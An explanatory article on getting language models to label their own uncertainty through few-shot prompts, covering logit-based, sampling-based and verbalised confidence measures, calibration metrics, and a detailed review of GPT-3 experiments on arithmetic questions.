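# Using few-shot prompts to make language models label their own uncertainty

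## What an uncertainty label is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text will continue. Its answers to questions read just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers have little to help them decide which ones to check. An uncertainty label is a mark that the model puts on its own answer to show how likely that answer is to be right. It may be a number ("80%"), a word ("probably") or a plain true or false.

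Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, is a cheap way to obtain such labels. The user writes a few worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model receives), and the model continues the pattern. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were. A complete prompt might look like this:

```
Question: What is the chemical symbol for gold?  Answer: Au  Confidence: 99%
Question: What is the capital of Australia?  Answer: Sydney  Confidence: 60%
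Question: How many bones does an adult horse have?  Answer: 205  Confidence: 40%
Question: Who was the first president of the United States?  Answer:
```

To complete the prompt, the model has to write an answer, then the word "Confidence", then a label. The answer about Australia is deliberately wrong (the capital is Canberra) because the label is about the chance that the answer is right, and examples without mistakes would hide that. The examples set the layout and the scale, but they don't indicate how sure the model should be about the first president. That information has to come from the model. Otherwise, the label is an imitation, and the model might write "60%" only because such numbers appeared in the examples.

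Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, used the same order of question, answer and confidence with OpenAI's GPT-3. Some runs had up to 50 examples in the prompt. They wanted labels that fit the model's own abilities rather than a person's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at multiplication, so if it copied human confidence, its labels would be too low on the quiz and too high on multiplication.

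How much the examples matter depends on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so without examples it may well follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions, so a user can ask it for an answer and a percentage without giving examples (a zero-shot prompt). Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes them as gaining ability by using more computation when they are asked a question. The working complicates some measurements of confidence because it comes before the answer.

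### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score, or logit, $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program generates text from a language model's probability distribution over the next token. The program selects a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always selects the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability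 of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

That product is the probability of one exact string of characters. In an invented example, a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.50 as its answer to the last question in the prompt, "George Washington" 0.45, "Thomas Jefferson" 0.03, and everything else 0.02. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.50, but the two wordings that name the same man total 0.95. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) named this effect, in which valid strings for one concept, even strings that differ only in a capital letter, have to share a fixed amount of probability. The more probability goes to "bathtub", the less remains for "whirlpool bath". A method that doesn't account for this will favour answers that have few paraphrases.

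If a claim has only two wordings, their probabilities can be added together. Lin, Hilton and Evans object that a complicated claim has too many paraphrases, and that it is too hard to say which wordings count. They also point out that someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine".

Even after adding up the wordings, the total of 0.95 is only the rate at which the model would produce the claim, and a model could produce a popular misconception at the same rate. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, therefore separate the distribution of what a model generates from its credence, the degree of belief it would assign to an answer being correct. The randomness in what it generates comes from how the program draws tokens, whereas the uncertainty in its credence is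 about the world. Treating the two as equal is an assumption, which they say the literature on repeated sampling usually makes without stating it. They also do not assume that a model has coherent credences at all.

### Estimates from token probabilities

Logit-based estimates take the model's token probabilities and compute a confidence from them. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, since the answer is a single letter and paraphrase hardly arises. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probability $P(k)$ that the model gives to each option letter $k$ and normalise over the four options:

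$$c_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)}, \qquad c = \max_k c_k$$

The formula divides each letter's share by the total for all four, and the largest result is the confidence. If A has 0.42, B 0.18, C 0.06 and D 0.04, the total is 0.70 and the confidence in A is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60.

The missing 0.30 went to tokens that are not option letters, such as spaces, punctuation or the opening word of a sentence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both a raw version of this confidence (0.42 here) and the normalised one (0.60). It points out that both use the first token the model writes, so neither gives the probability of the final answer when the model reasons in writing first. The option letters may then hold very little of the first token's probability, and normalising scales that small share up to a total of 1, as if the model had been choosing only among the options.

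For answers in free text there is no list of options to normalise over. Terranova and colleagues use the mean probability of the answer's $L$ tokens in that case:

$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

Token probabilities are averaged because their product shrinks with every token, so a long correct sentence would score below a short correct word. But the average can be high even for an answer the model would rarely give. Suppose "George" has a probability of 0.46, and "Washington" has a probability of 0.98 after "George". The product is 0.45 and the mean is 0.72. If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.03 and "Jefferson" has 0.99 after it, the mean is 0.51, although the model would give that answer only about three times in a hundred. Shorinwa and colleagues warn of this case, in which a wrong first token makes the tokens after it nearly certain.

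A geometric mean, the $L$-th root of the product, falls further when a single token is improbable and gives "Thomas Jefferson" 0.17. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this version has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. In their view, correcting for length amounts to claiming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes about right.

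Another way around the problem is to measure uncertainty only at the start of the answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", takes the $K$ most probable tokens at the first position with real content, and scores how evenly the probability is spread over them. The score runs from 0, when all $K$ are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. It requires only one answer from the model and no follow-up questions. A split between "Washington" and "George" would still lower the score, even though both can begin the same answer.

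P(True) avoids the wording problem by changing the question. The model first answers as usual. A second prompt then presents the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, and the confidence is the normalised probability of the token "True":

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

P(True) uses the probability of the same token however the answer names Washington. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a closely related measure the indirect logit, and list as one of its advantages that it can handle questions with several correct answers. P(True) can also be a few-shot method. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put a few worked examples in the prompt and show the model some alternative answers alongside the one it is judging.

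### Estimates from repeated samples

Sampling-based estimates need no probabilities. The user puts the same question to the model several times, with random sampling switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. If $n_k$ of $N$ samples give answer $k$, the agreement rate is

$$c = \frac{\max_k n_k}{N}$$

Ask ten times for the capital of Australia, get "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times, and the confidence in Canberra is 0.7.

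Comparing sampled answers requires a rule for which ones count as the same. *The First Token Knows* describes several rules, under which answers match if they share the same full string after some tidying, the same first three words, the same first word, or the same meaning. To match by meaning, Matta and colleagues have a language model sort the samples into groups, leaving out refusals and answers that broke off early. In their main experiments, the同 model that wrote the answers also sorts them. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question, which they check with a smaller model trained to recognise entailment.

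They built semantic entropy on these groups. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when everything falls on one outcome and grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more equal. Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings $m$, where the probability of a meaning is the sum over all the wordings $s$ that express it:

$$SE = -\sum_{m} p(m)\,\ln p(m), \qquad p(m) = \sum_{s \in m} p(s)$$

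The paper's example is a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Grouping the two Paris answers because they mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

This version requires the probability of each sampled string. For models whose string probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete variant that uses the share of samples in each group instead. They draw ten samples per question. For the seven Canberra answers and three Sydney answers, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats.

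Entropy can change while agreement stays the same. If the three answers other than Canberra had been Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would rise to 0.94 because those three answers all differ. Entropy also has no fixed maximum. Ten different answers give 2.30 nats, and a hundred give 4.61. Entropy can rank answers by uncertainty, but it is not the probability that an answer is right.

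Both measures depend on how the samples are grouped by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where some samples gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The program put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the difference probably did not matter for the question. A more serious limit is that repeated sampling only exposes errors that vary between samples. A model that has learned a common mistake from its training data will repeat it in all ten samples and score a perfect 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their method to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

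### Confidence in numbers and words

The prompt about gold, Australia and horses elicits verbalised confidence, which means that the model writes its confidence out as text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, describes two ways to use such text. It can report an estimate that another method has produced, or the model can arrive at the estimate and state it in one step, as it does when it writes a few-shot label.

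The simplest uncertainty label is a number, written as a percentage, a decimal between 0 and 1, or a score out of ten. Numbers can look more exact than they are. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round numbers, so "65%" in ordinary speech is an approximation.

Ordered classes look less precise than numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and gave each a word, from "lowest" to "highest". To score a label, they converted it to the midpoint of its interval, so "medium" counts as 0.5. The scale is coarse but explicit, so everyone who knows the intervals reads a label the same way.

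Hedging words such as "possibly" have no fixed numerical values. In the human studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. A researcher who wants to score hedges has to give them values, either by choosing the values directly or by using people's ratings. Terranova and colleagues argue that a single value misrepresents a word like this. They ask several readers for a lower and an upper bound on the probability each expression conveys, and fit a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1 to the answers.

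Every verbalised label is text, generated by the same process as the model's other tokens. Nothing in that process ensures that the "90%" after an answer matches the probability with which the model chose the answer. Matta and colleagues note that a self-report does not depend on the assumption that sampling reflects belief, but it does assume that the model has accurate access to its own uncertainty and can place it correctly on the scale.

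### What each estimate requires

Surveys group the methods by how much access the user has to the model's internals. Shorinwa and colleagues call a method white-box if it uses internal quantities such as token probabilities. Black-box methods use only the model's text, which is all that some commercial models provide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the families by access and by how much computation they need relative to one ordinary answer. The table follows this scheme and adds the details of each measure.

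| Estimate | Access | Work for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised option probability, mean token probability | Token probabilities | One answer |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One answer and one short check |
| Agreement rate | Text | As many answers as samples, plus grouping |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text for the discrete variant | As many answers as samples, plus comparisons of meaning |
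| Verbalised confidence | Text | One answer and a few more tokens |

Sampling methods cost more than the other kinds. Yang and colleagues estimate that some methods cost 2 to 20 times as much as a normal answer, or more, and doubt that users and providers will pay that. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning for every sample, so the cost rises in proportion. Comparing ten samples in pairs takes at most 45 checks, but Kuhn and colleagues consider this a minor expense because the model that compares the answers is far smaller than the one that writes them. A few-shot prompt also adds cost, since the model must read the examples each time, but the user pays for that reading instead of for ten answers.

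### How to score a set of labels

A single answer cannot show that its uncertainty label is wrong. If a model gives an answer 90% confidence and the answer is false, the label still allowed a 10% chance of that. Scoring therefore requires many answers, each with a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For example, a model might label ten answers 90% and another ten 60%, and get six right in each group.

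Calibration is how closely the labels match accuracy. Lin, Lan and colleagues call a set of labels calibrated if $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every value $p$ that occurs, so 70% of the answers labeled 70% are right. In the example, the 60% labels are perfectly calibrated and the 90% labels are overconfident by 30 points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one figure. It sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with the size of the bin as weight:

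$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this example, the result is ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15, where zero is perfect. Some studies report similar measures. Lin, Hilton and Evans put equal numbers of answers in each bin and call the result the mean absolute deviation, which is also 0.15 here. Matta and colleagues average the squared gaps and take the square root of the average, which gives 0.21. The choice of measure can therefore affect how methods compare.

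The Brier score looks at each answer by itself, with no bins:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A right answer labelled 90% has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 60%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 5.7, so the Brier score, which is the mean over the twenty answers, is 0.285. Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

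Labels can also be scored on discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher labels than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher label in 24 pairs and the lower label in another 24, and the remaining 48 are ties. AUROC is therefore (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. The 60% labels, which are half of the total, are perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help a user pick out right answers because the 90% and 60% groups have the same error rate.

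Two other sets of labels, again for twenty answers of which twelve are right, make the difference plainer.

| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% (six right), ten at 60% (six right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90% (nine right), ten at 60% (three right) | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.81 |
| Twenty at 60% (twelve right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Moving three right answers from the 60% group to the 90% group makes the labels useful without changing the calibration error. Labelling every answer 60% would bring the error to zero, but the labels would be useless. Matta and colleagues use a constant predictor like this to argue that calibration cannot be the only test of a confidence estimate. They add that calibration always depends on both the labels and the questions. Labels that fit a whole benchmark may be far off on one of its topics, and on the questions the model gets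 wrong, any label above zero is too high.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the labels separate easy cases from hard ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe a decomposition in which the score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for that separation, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. With 60% of answers right, the accuracy term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row of the table. The original labels have a penalty of 0.045 and no credit, so their score is 0.285. The second set has the same penalty and a credit of 0.09, so its score is 0.195.

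AUROC measures only how well the labels rank the answers, so unlike ECE it can't detect percentages that are too high or too low. If a model halved all its labels, from 90% and 60% to 45% and 30%, its AUROC would stay the same while the percentages became misleading. Anyone who has a sample of questions with known answers can fix this more easily than poor ranking, because they can replace each label with the accuracy observed for it, but they can't recover distinctions that the labels never contained. Applied to the original labels, this correction changes 90% to 60% and yields the constant predictor.

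### Uncertainty about the world and variety in the answer

The definitions so far do not separate two kinds of uncertainty that the literature distinguishes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or real variety and does not. Shorinwa and colleagues give the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as an epistemic case. A model may get it wrong, but the digit is 5, and better training would resolve the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues count well-chosen few-shot examples among the things that can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, so no amount of data and no example in the prompt can improve on 50%.

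In the formal version that Lin, Lan and colleagues set out, one imagines many models with different parameters $\theta$, all compatible with the training data, and splits the entropy $H$ of their averaged prediction for an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average spread within each model, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the mutual information between answer and parameters. It measures how much the models disagree, which is the epistemic part. If half the models are certain of Canberra and half are certain of Sydney, their average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it epistemic. If every model gives a coin even odds, the entropy is also 0.69 nats, but all of it is aleatoric. In practice a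 user has only one model, so the epistemic term is zero by construction and the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, and the boundary between the two parts depends on which set of models they choose to imagine.

A label should reflect how likely the answer is to be correct, which can differ from how often the model gives that answer. For example, Lin, Hilton and Evans asked GPT-3 to name any prime number below 208. Ten samples might give ten different primes, all correct. The agreement rate would be 0.1 and the probability of each wording low, because the question has many correct answers. A label on the answer "197" should still be close to 100%, since the only relevant uncertainty is whether 197 is prime.

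## GPT-3 labels its arithmetic answers after up to 50 examples

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people began to write prompts that made it comment on its own reliability. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* discusses one by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. The prompt began with a description of an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two nonsense questions as examples. It worked, although Cammarata had tried few others and said it might have been luck. The writer Gwern Branwen called such prompts "uncertainty prompts".

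Branwen's own prompts from 2020 used finer distinctions. They had GPT-3 put a tag such as "remote" or "highly likely" before each answer to a trivia question. One user who tried the method asked for half of 102, and GPT-3 gave 50.5 with the tag "remote". The correct answer is 51, so the low tag was appropriate. The same user found that the tags could also steer GPT-3. When it kept replying that it did not know, the user typed "highly likely" where the tag belonged, and GPT-3 continued with a sensible answer, though the user thought this might be a fluke. GPT-3 writes the answer as a continuation of text that includes the tag, so the tag can influence the answer but cannot be a judgement of it, since the answer has not been written yet.

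Lin, Hilton and Evans cite Branwen's prompts as a demonstration on simple trivia, with examples and questions from the same domain. In their own 2022 experiments, they put the label after the answer, checked it against accuracy, and tested GPT-3 on kinds of questions that were not in the examples. In the preprint's abstract, they said this was, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of calibrated uncertainty in natural language. The abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* omits that claim.

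### An arithmetic test and its labels

The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks with questions generated by a program. Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, set by the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Each level of a task is a sub-task. GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks, so good labels had to vary too, and GPT-3 could not produce them by imitating human confidence.

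| Question set | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Sample question | GPT-3's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 - 3? | 21% |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? | 65% |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? | Lower than Add-subtract |

In the main experiments, all the examples came from Add-subtract, and the other two sets served as tests. Multi-answer differs more from Add-subtract than Multiply-divide does. Its questions have many correct answers and involve new concepts such as primes, and GPT-3 gets far more of them right. A model that reproduced the typical label from the examples would be very underconfident on Multi-answer and slightly overconfident on Multiply-divide.

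GPT-3 first answered every question with greedy decoding and no examples. Lin, Hilton and Evans then kept those answers fixed and scored only the confidence GPT-3 assigned to them, so better arithmetic could not improve the score. They used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Smaller models got so many answers wrong that labeling every answer 0% would have been reasonably calibrated.

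The examples needed labels, and nobody knew how sure GPT-3 "really" was of an answer. The researchers used its track record instead. For each sub-task $T$ they sampled 100 questions and counted the right answers:

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{\text{number of right answers}}{100}$$

Every question from that sub-task then received the same label. If GPT-3 answered 59 of 100 questions correctly, the label was 59% for both its right and wrong answers.

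This method mislabels easy items in hard groups. GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers, so the correct answer 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label. Similarly, a sample prompt with five examples shows 57,368 correctly rounded to 57,400, with a confidence of 19%. Four of the five answers in that prompt are right, and their labels run from 19% to 67%. The wrong answer, 4,895 − 247 = 2,352, has a label of 0%.

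These labels are right on average across a sub-task, but they don't reflect differences between individual answers. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right. The ideal labels are 100% and 0%, which would give a perfect Brier score of 0. The method labels both answers 50%, and a model that learns to reproduce those labels scores 0.25.

The researchers ran into this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further to change its weights. As training went on, GPT-3 matched the sub-task labels more closely, but its Brier score on individual answers stopped improving or got worse. They therefore stopped after about 2,700 of their roughly 10,000 labelled items.

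### From one example to fifty

The few-shot experiment did not change GPT-3's weights. For each test question, Lin, Hilton and Evans drew $k$ new examples at random from Add-subtract and put them in the prompt, each with its answer and label. The prompt ended with the test question, GPT-3's earlier answer to it, and the word "Confidence:", and GPT-3 generated the text that followed. The researchers varied $k$ from 1 to 50.

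They did not simply take the most probable label as the result. They looked at the five most probable tokens $t_1,\dots,t_5$ at that position and added up the percentages $v(t_i)$ that the tokens stand for, each weighted by its probability:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p(t_i)\,v(t_i)$$

In a hypothetical example, GPT-3 assigns a probability of 0.40 to "60", 0.30 to "50", 0.15 to "70", 0.10 to "40" and 0.05 to "0". Greedy decoding would output "60%", while the weighted sum is 24 + 15 + 10.5 + 4 + 0 = 53.5%, which GPT-3 might never output.

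With few examples, GPT-3's confidence was visibly uncalibrated on both test sets. Calibration began to improve at $k=25$, and at $k=50$ it was close to that of the model fine-tuned on more than 2,500 items. This comparison is a visual judgement from calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence, because the paper gives no error scores for the few-shot runs.

The comparison also favoured the few-shot method, because its labels were read with the weighted sum, while the fine-tuned labels on the same graph came from greedy decoding. The weighted sum makes little difference for the fine-tuned model, lowering its calibration error on Multi-answer from 16.4 to 14.6 percentage points and leaving it almost unchanged on Multiply-divide. The researchers report that the gap between the two readings is larger when GPT-3 has seen few examples, as in the few-shot runs.

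The paper acknowledges that the weighted sum is "less in the spirit of verbalized probabilities". It combines a verbalised label with a logit-based estimate. The scale comes from the written examples, but calculating the result requires token probabilities, so a user who sees only text cannot apply the method directly. Such a user could approximate the sum by randomly sampling the model's label several times and averaging, which uses a few extra tokens per run. A single written label from a 50-example prompt may be less well calibrated than the published curves.

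Drawing new examples for every question also mattered. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent example in the prompt, and the results varied a great deal from one set to another. GPT-3 may still copy the last example when the examples are drawn at random, but if that example is labelled 19% for one question and 67% for the next, the copying adds noise to individual labels instead of pushing them all in the same direction. Most people who write a few-shot prompt reuse it unchanged, so their labels are more exposed to this bias.

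The wording of the labels made little difference. When fine-tuning GPT-3 to express its confidence in words instead of percentages, the researchers first used a scale from "lowest" to "highest", then replaced it with five arbitrary names (john, sam, matt, dan and tom). They kept the names, which worked slightly better. GPT-3 had to learn from the training items which range of accuracy each name stood for. This suggests that a label in this setup works as a code for a group of questions, and that GPT-3 doesn't need the ordinary meanings of confidence words. But the fine-tuning used thousands of items, and familiar words might help more when a prompt contains only a few examples.

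### Fine-tuned labels and token probabilities

Lin, Hilton and Evans compared the error scores of the fine-tuned labels with those of three other estimates. The answer logit is the normalised probability of GPT-3's own answer and requires no training. For the true/false logit, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to mark its answers true or false and took the probability of "True". This training used whether each answer was correct instead of the average accuracy on its sub-task. The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, chosen to minimise the Brier score on Add-subtract.

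The table below also includes estimates from a regression on surface features of the question and from a linear probe, which the researchers used to look for explanations. All scores are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. MSE (mean squared error) is the Brier score, and MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the calibration error.

| Estimate | Multi-answer MSE | Multiply-divide MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MAD |
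|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised numbers, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Verbalised words, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| True/false logit, fine-tuned | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |
| Regression on surface features | 29.7 | 17.7 | 31.2 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 14.0 | 30.1 | 14.2 |

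These figures come from the June 2022 revision of the preprint, which gives different scores for the fine-tuned labels in two tables. The main results table gives the scores for the percentage version. The first row of a later table, on possible explanations, gives the scores for the word version, which uses the five names, but is labeled only "verbalized probability". An appendix resolves the mismatch by listing both versions side by side.

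On Multi-answer, the verbalised numbers scored much better on both measures. The answer logit was at a disadvantage because GPT-3 spreads its probability over many correct answers. The true/false logit does not have this problem, but it still scored badly. The researchers suspect that it overfitted, since the early stopping that helped the verbalised labels was not available for it.

On Multiply-divide, where each question has one correct answer, the methods rank differently. The answer logit has the best MSE and the true/false logit has the best MAD. The verbalised numbers have a slightly worse MSE than the constant and more than twice its MAD. The word version does better, beating the constant on MSE but not on MAD. Lin, Hilton and Evans say that words and numbers perform similarly, but the differences between the two rows are large enough to change which method scores better.

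The constant baseline is also useful for working out how much information the other estimates contain. If average accuracy on a test set is $a$, a constant label $c$ has a Brier score of

$$BS = a(1-a) + (a-c)^2$$

The constant's MAD is the distance between $a$ and $c$. On Multi-answer that distance is 0.311 and the Brier score is 0.341, so $a(1-a)$ is about 0.244. Together with the Multiply-divide figures, this puts average accuracy at about 58% on Multi-answer, 18% on Multiply-divide and 26% on Add-subtract. The medians differ because accuracy is unevenly spread over the sub-tasks. A constant chosen with full knowledge of the test set would get a Brier score no better than 0.244 on Multi-answer and 0.146 on Multiply-divide.

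The verbalised numbers score 22.0 on Multi-answer, better than that limit of 24.4, so they must separate likely successes from likely failures to some extent. On Multiply-divide they score 15.5, worse than the limit of 14.6. The rest of the table shows that a poor Brier score need not mean poor separation. On Multi-answer, separation lowers the Brier score by at least about 5 points for both the true/false logit and the verbalised numbers. These are rough lower limits, but they indicate that the true/false logit failed mainly because its probabilities were far too low. Adjusting them using a sample of Multi-answer questions with known answers could have corrected much of that error.

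The fine-tuned labels were also too low on Multi-answer, but by less. GPT-3 had been trained on a set in which most answers were wrong, and it seemed to write a percentage only if that exact percentage had occurred in training. When the researchers swapped the sets and trained it on Multiply-divide, where labels above 50% are rare, the calibration error of its verbalised numbers on Multi-answer rose from 16.4 to 40.7. This was worse than the answer logit (33.7) and slightly worse than a constant (39.5). The word version still had the lowest error, at 30.2. The range of labels in training therefore limits how far a model's own labels can follow a change in difficulty. A few-shot prompt in which every example has a low label may well have the same effect.

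### Where the signal might come from

Lin, Hilton and Evans call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally. They point out that a model could be calibrated without being honest by imitating a well-calibrated person. They explain the labels by proposing that GPT-3 already had internal features related to whether its answers were right. In their account, ordinary prompts left those features unused, and the 50 examples only indicated which of the model's features to use for the task.

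Their main argument for this view is the small number of examples. Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks, so 50 random examples include only about 40 of them, mostly once each, and none of the sub-tasks in the two test sets. A new way of recognising errors that also works on primes and remainders would be hard to learn from so few examples. A feature that is already present needs much less evidence, since the examples only have to pick it out and link it to a scale.

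A rival explanation is that GPT-3 copied its answer logits into words. It could do this in principle, because the answer is in the prompt and the model computes probabilities for the answer's tokens as it processes them. But the labels would then have been as underconfident on Multi-answer as the answer logit, and they were much better. The researchers also compared the errors of the two methods on each sub-task of Multiply-divide and found only a moderate correlation, whereas the word and number labels correlated strongly with each other. GPT-3 was evidently not just reporting the answer logit, though it may have used it in part. On Multiply-divide the answer logit had a much lower MSE than either kind of label, so the labels did not use some of the information in it.

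Longer numbers are harder to add, so a model could also produce passable labels by counting digits, without assessing its answer. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict a probability from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It learned from the same sub-task labels as GPT-3.

Their comparison used the word version, which beat the regression on all four scores. Its margin in MSE was 5 points on Multiply-divide but only 0.7 on Multi-answer. With the number version, the lead on Multi-answer would have been 7.7 points, but the calibration error on Multiply-divide would have been slightly worse than the regression's (19.0 against 18.5).

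The regression was also a weak baseline. It was trained on addition and subtraction, so it could not learn how much harder multiplication is. GPT-3's training data included a lot of text about arithmetic, from which it could have learned that multiplying is harder than adding and that naming a number below 100 is trivial. A rule based on this general knowledge would produce sensible labels on the test sets without any information about GPT-3's own answers. 50 examples would also be enough to pick out such a simple rule, so the argument from the small number of examples does not count against this explanation.

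More direct evidence comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the embedding of a question and its answer, whether the answer was right. On Multiply-divide, the probe had an MSE of 14.0, better than the constant baseline (15.3) and the regression (17.7). Right and wrong answers also formed fairly distinct groups when a trained projection reduced the embeddings to two dimensions.

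On Multi-answer, however, the probe's MSE was 31.2, worse than the regression's 29.7. The embeddings came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, and the researchers only expected the original model to give similar results. The probe's input also included the question along with the answer, so it may have detected hard questions rather than wrong answers. Even if GPT-3 contains information about its errors, extracting it with a probe does not prove that GPT-3 uses it to write labels.

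In slides about the work, Lin, Hilton and Evans answer "No" to whether GPT-3 learned to output its logits, "Not for heuristics we tested" to whether it used surface heuristics, and "Maybe" to whether it used features it had before fine-tuning. Apart from the argument about 50 examples, the tests of these explanations all used fine-tuned labels or embeddings, so they are evidence about the few-shot labels only if few-shot and fine-tuned labels have the same source.

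The way the researchers made the labels leaves open whether GPT-3 was judging its own ability or the general difficulty of the questions. Each example told GPT-3 how often it succeeds at a kind of question, so the best way to continue the pattern was to estimate how hard each kind is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) raises the same concern about models trained to predict whether they know an answer, since they might be learning how hard a question is in general. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs equally difficult questions that a model gets right in some cases and wrong in others, or a second model with different weaknesses. Later studies made comparisons of that kind.

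## Anthropic's models judge their own answers true or false after 20 examples

In July 2022, two months after Lin, Hilton and Evans posted their GPT-3 experiments, the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Saurav Kadavath and Jared Kaplan designed and ran most of the experiments, on models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, almost all of them base models. GPT-3 had written its confidence as a percentage, but Anthropic's models only had to choose between "True" and "False", and the researchers took the probability of "True" as the confidence. The examples in the prompt could therefore label each answer true or false, without the percentages that Lin, Hilton and Evans had worked out for whole groups of questions.

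### Picking an option and judging an answer

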